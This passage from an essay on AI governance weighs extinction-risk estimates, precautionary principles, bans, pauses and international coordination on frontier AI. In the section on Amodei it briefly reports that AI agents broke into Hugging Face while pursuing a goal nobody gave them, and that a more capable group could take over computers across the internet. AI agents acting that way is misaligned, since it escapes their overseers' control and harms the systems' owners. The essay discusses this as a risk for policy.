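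No such record exists for dangers people have created, so the estimates are again degrees of belief. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His estimates for all risks other than AI add up to about 9%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave a median of 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI. Specialists gave 6% and 3%.

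The last column of the table assumes that AI would remove every other risk, which is the best case for building it soon.

| Estimate | Extinction risk from causes other than AI | Average per year | Most that a ten-year delay could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Natural causes only: probably below 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.001% | 0.01 points |
| Forecasters in the tournament | About 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% | 0.08 points |
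| Specialists in the tournament | About 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.4 points |
| Ord | About 9% in a century | 0.09% | 0.9 points |

Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate. Ord's figure includes catastrophes that people would survive, and more than a third of it is for unforeseen dangers. The yearly averages would be too low for the next decade if the danger is greatest then. Even so, none of the estimates comes close to the 0.2% a year at which delay stops being worthwhile in the example.

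An r of 0.3% would mean that humanity has about a one-in-four chance of dying out within a century from causes other than AI. Few published estimates are that high. The astronomer Martin Rees gave our civilisation no better than even odds of lasting this century, but that estimate includes a collapse of civilisation that people could survive.

The comparison also applies to people who think the risk from AI is small. The tournament's forecasters put the extinction risk from AI at only 0.38%, but by their figures a ten-year delay would add at most 0.08 percentage points of risk from other causes. The delay would therefore lower the total risk if it removed just over a fifth of the risk from AI. They can still oppose it because it would postpone cures and wealth, but they can hardly argue that AI is needed to save humanity from extinction.

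### Precautionary principles

Since both p and r are guesses, some writers have looked for rules that do without probabilities. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option with the best worst case, a rule called maximin. He defends it only under four conditions, the first three of which come from John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
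2. They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that they can hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

AI meets the third condition, because it could kill everyone. It probably meets the first, because estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to 99.99%. The second is harder to meet. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People with a disease that AI might soon cure care very much about that gain. A halt that left existing models in use would come closer to meeting the second condition, because it would guarantee a higher minimum.

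MIRI and its critics disagree about the fourth condition. This condition also reintroduces probabilities, because calling an outcome realistic means it is likely enough to take seriously.

Even when all four conditions hold, maximin may not determine whether to halt AI development. People might die out during a halt, for example in a pandemic that AI would have stopped, so both options have the same worst case. Gardiner's fourth condition could break the tie if extinction from AI is realistic and extinction during a halt is not. That is reasonable to believe about a three-year halt, but hard to believe about a century-long one if engineered pandemics are anywhere near as dangerous as Ord estimates.

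The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong precautionary principles paralyse people by forbidding both an action and the failure to take it. In 2007 he proposed a milder version for catastrophes, under which regulators should take precautions against a possible catastrophe even if they cannot assign it a probability, but should also consider what the precautions cost and what dangers they create. Under this version, the case for outside inspectors or a short delay is strong because they cost little. A long ban needs more support, and to find it regulators would have to compare, at least roughly, the dangers of a ban with those of continued development.

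Orri Stefánsson, who also criticised the de minimis rule, raised a more general problem in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019). He proved that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, given some conditions that many people think rational choices must meet. AI policy shows why people need such trade-offs. Banning the training of larger models might remove most of the danger. Withdrawing existing models would remove a little more, and closing university computing departments would remove a little more than that. If avoiding catastrophe always comes first, there is no point at which to stop adding restrictions. Stefánsson lets his readers choose whether to give up the principle, reject one of his conditions, or refuse to apply the principle in such cases.

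### One model or all of them

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts that a precautionary principle would lead to a ban on AI. She was replying to a paper by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI, including by banning it. Vredenburgh starts with a simple version of the principle, under which decision-makers should not choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. A government that considered one slightly better model alone would probably have to allow it, because the model adds very little risk and brings significant benefits, but it would probably have to be cautious if it considered all such models together.

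The principle does not determine which of these is the right way to decide. Governments also cannot find a policy that passes on both, because the verdicts conflict. Setting a threshold for the total may not help, since Vredenburgh expects the threshold to be vague, and one more model never seems to cross it. She thinks politicians would take the narrow view, as they have with climate change.

In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a point about politics but argue that a decision-maker who applied the principle ideally would ban AI at some stage. This year's development makes next year's more likely, because businesses and governments come to depend on AI and find it harder to give up. A decision-maker should count that effect as part of the harm. The total risk also keeps growing, so it must pass the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can identify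 when.

Their first reason is more persuasive. A model might have an extinction risk of only 0.01% but make it five percentage points more likely that companies will later build a system with a 10% risk. That effect would add 0.5 percentage points to the total risk, fifty times the model's own risk, and a government could see it while considering one model at a time. The second reason works only for someone who has already decided to add up the risks, and Vredenburgh says the principle leaves that decision open. But vagueness should not prevent a government from drawing a line, since speed limits are also somewhat arbitrary and drivers can still obey them.

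Cappelen and his co-authors think a ban is more likely to result from an accident than from careful reflection. Vredenburgh agrees, but objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of an accident that would win support for a ban would be using the victims as a mere means. Without that intention, humanity would depend on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to cause a ban but mild enough for humanity to survive. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents. They want people to be ready to press for a ban when an accident happens.

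Some dangers may also give no warning of this kind. Vredenburgh uses the example of banks, which for years held smaller and smaller cash reserves without visible trouble, until one shock could bring down the system. If AI were gradually weakening economic or military systems in the same way, governments would have to look for the weakness themselves, as central banks now do with stress tests.

The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred have suggested that mass unemployment might build support for a ban even without an accident. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery and labour unrest has usually only delayed automation. The only lasting ban they mention is New Jersey's ban on drivers pumping their own petrol.

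Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, rejects waiting for another warning shot. The delay comparison also gives no reason to wait, since an accident changes what voters will support much more than it changes the risk.

### Bans, pauses and a slower pace

People who want to halt AI may mean very different things.

| Policy | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
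| Permanent ban | A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders | Only if legislators repeal it |
| Conditional ban | The 2025 statement on superintelligence | When people have met conditions on safety and consent |
| Pause | A proposed halt to training new frontier models | After a period, such as ten years |
| Slower pace | Amodei's plan | It limits speed, so development never stops |

Most proposed bans concern superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms every human at almost all mental tasks. They would still allow translation programs and models that help doctors. The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If AI could one day be very safe, a permanent ban would give up the protection AI could provide. Supporters of the ban might answer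 that legislators could repeal it later, whereas extinction is irreversible.

More than 71,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted without strong public support and broad scientific agreement on safety. Its stated concerns include extinction, lost freedoms, economic displacement and threats to national security, so people can sign it without believing that extinction is likely.

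MIRI gives a simpler reason for halting development. It considers extinction the most likely outcome if anyone soon builds superintelligence with methods like today's, so it wants a moratorium that every country helps to enforce, "for as long as necessary". On MIRI's estimate of the danger, the comparison clearly favors delay. If the risk is 90%, lowering it by one percentage point would justify eleven years of delay, even with Ord's figure for other dangers.

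The condition for lifting a ban can matter as much as the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), proposes a halt that lasts until development can proceed without risks such as extinction. If that means no risk at all, the halt is permanent, for the same reason that the zero-risk version of the principle forbids everything. Scientists might also be unable to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. A conditional ban can realistically end only if it permits research on existing models and states how much risk is acceptable.

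Amodei wants AI development to slow down, and he gives two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. In November, however, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be developed safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

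Amodei's proposed law is stronger than the word "pacing" suggests. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* adds that the company will try a 14-day wait of its own after training a model that advances the frontier.

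A six-week delay easily passes the test. On Ord's figure, it adds about 0.01 percentage points of other risk, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than one in 10,000. But such a short delay may not achieve much. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. The criticism is fair because the rest of Amodei's position depends on that belief. If the main problem is that nobody knows how to give a system safe goals, working more carefully with the same methods will not solve it.

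OpenAI took a similar position on the same day, 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. That amounts to accepting a duty to stop in some circumstances. But OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

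### If others will build it anyway

A company can stop only its own work, and its managers may think rivals would take its place. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job developing chemical weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would develop them with more enthusiasm. Utilitarianism seems to require George to take the job. Many deontologists would say that he may refuse, because he is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not for his replacement's. Similarly, a company with a duty not to endanger everyone cannot excuse breaching it by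 pointing out that a rival would have done the same.

Even for a utilitarian, the argument works only if the company's departure would make little difference. Suppose a careful company would build a system with a 5% extinction risk, and its rival would build one with a 6% risk. If the careful company left, the rival would take longer, and each extra year of safety work would remove a tenth of the remaining risk. With one extra year, the rival's risk would be 5.4%, so the careful company should stay. With three extra years, it would be about 4.4%. Adding 0.3 points for the other dangers people would face in those years still keeps the total below 5%, so the careful company should leave.

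A leading company probably speeds up its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, though he believes Anthropic's example also leads others to adopt better safety practices. thezvi replies that this draws competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety standards he considers far too low.

Companies can also slow down on their own for a short time. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic then delayed its next model. Neither company lost its place in the industry, but a delay of weeks is weak evidence about what would happen after a delay of years.

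Governments have more power than companies and therefore a different duty. A law can stop every company in a country, so none of them can say that a domestic rival would go ahead. Amodei wants binding rules partly because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public. OpenAI would rely more on standards agreed between companies, which would leave that danger in place.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies addressed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" to the US government. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories believe the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress deliberately, and want the government to support an international effort to develop them. The statement does not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*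 points out. People who disagree about whether to halt AI development can agree on developing these tools, because a country that may need to slow down later should find out now how to do it.

A national law still leaves other countries free to continue developing AI. Cappelen and colleagues expect that a ban in Europe alone would hardly reduce the danger, because the United States and China would carry on. President Donald Trump uses this argument against a slowdown in the United States. He told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump and his allies also consider the safety concerns overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

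In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse questions how seriously some people take their own warnings about China. David Sacks, who helped write the White House's AI policy, has predicted that America will lose its place as the leading country if China wins, yet he has also argued for selling China all but the latest Nvidia chips. This is a good reason to doubt Sacks, but the argument about China does not depend on him. Amodei also fears that authoritarian states will build AI first, and he wants to keep the chip restrictions. If Sacks is right that China is three to six months behind, America could slow down for three months without losing its lead.

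Whether two countries can stop together depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose that getting ahead, or not falling behind, is worth 10 to each country, and that extinction would be a loss of 1,000 to each. If racing alone creates a 5% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 50, so a country would prefer to stop if the other stopped too. If the other raced anyway, joining in might add only half a percentage point of risk, an expected loss of 5, so the country would race to avoid falling behind. In this case both countries want an agreement and need only a way to trust it. But if their leaders think that racing alone adds just half a point, each will race whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections alone would not end it. Persuading leaders that the danger is real could therefore help an agreement as much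 as better enforcement would.

A halt may be easier to enforce than critics assume. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Several of the researchers explain the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Training a model far beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which would be hard for a country to hide.

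The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, a project that needs 300,000 chips today would need about 300 after ten years, and inspectors could easily miss those. The first years would be risky too, because countries would still have their old chips. To reduce part of this risk, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that moves towards superintelligence. This ban would slow the fall in the computing power needed for training, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what scientists are working on.

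The political obstacle is larger for now. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have refused to slow AI through regulation. In November, however, after Meta's head of AI warned that superintelligence was arriving, US Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

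A government that cannot stop its rivals still has a duty to reduce the risk. It can limit its own companies as far as its lead allows, and it can offer to stop if others do. Refusing even to discuss a joint halt is much harder to defend, because the offer has almost no downside and does not require the country to slow down alone. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to slow down.
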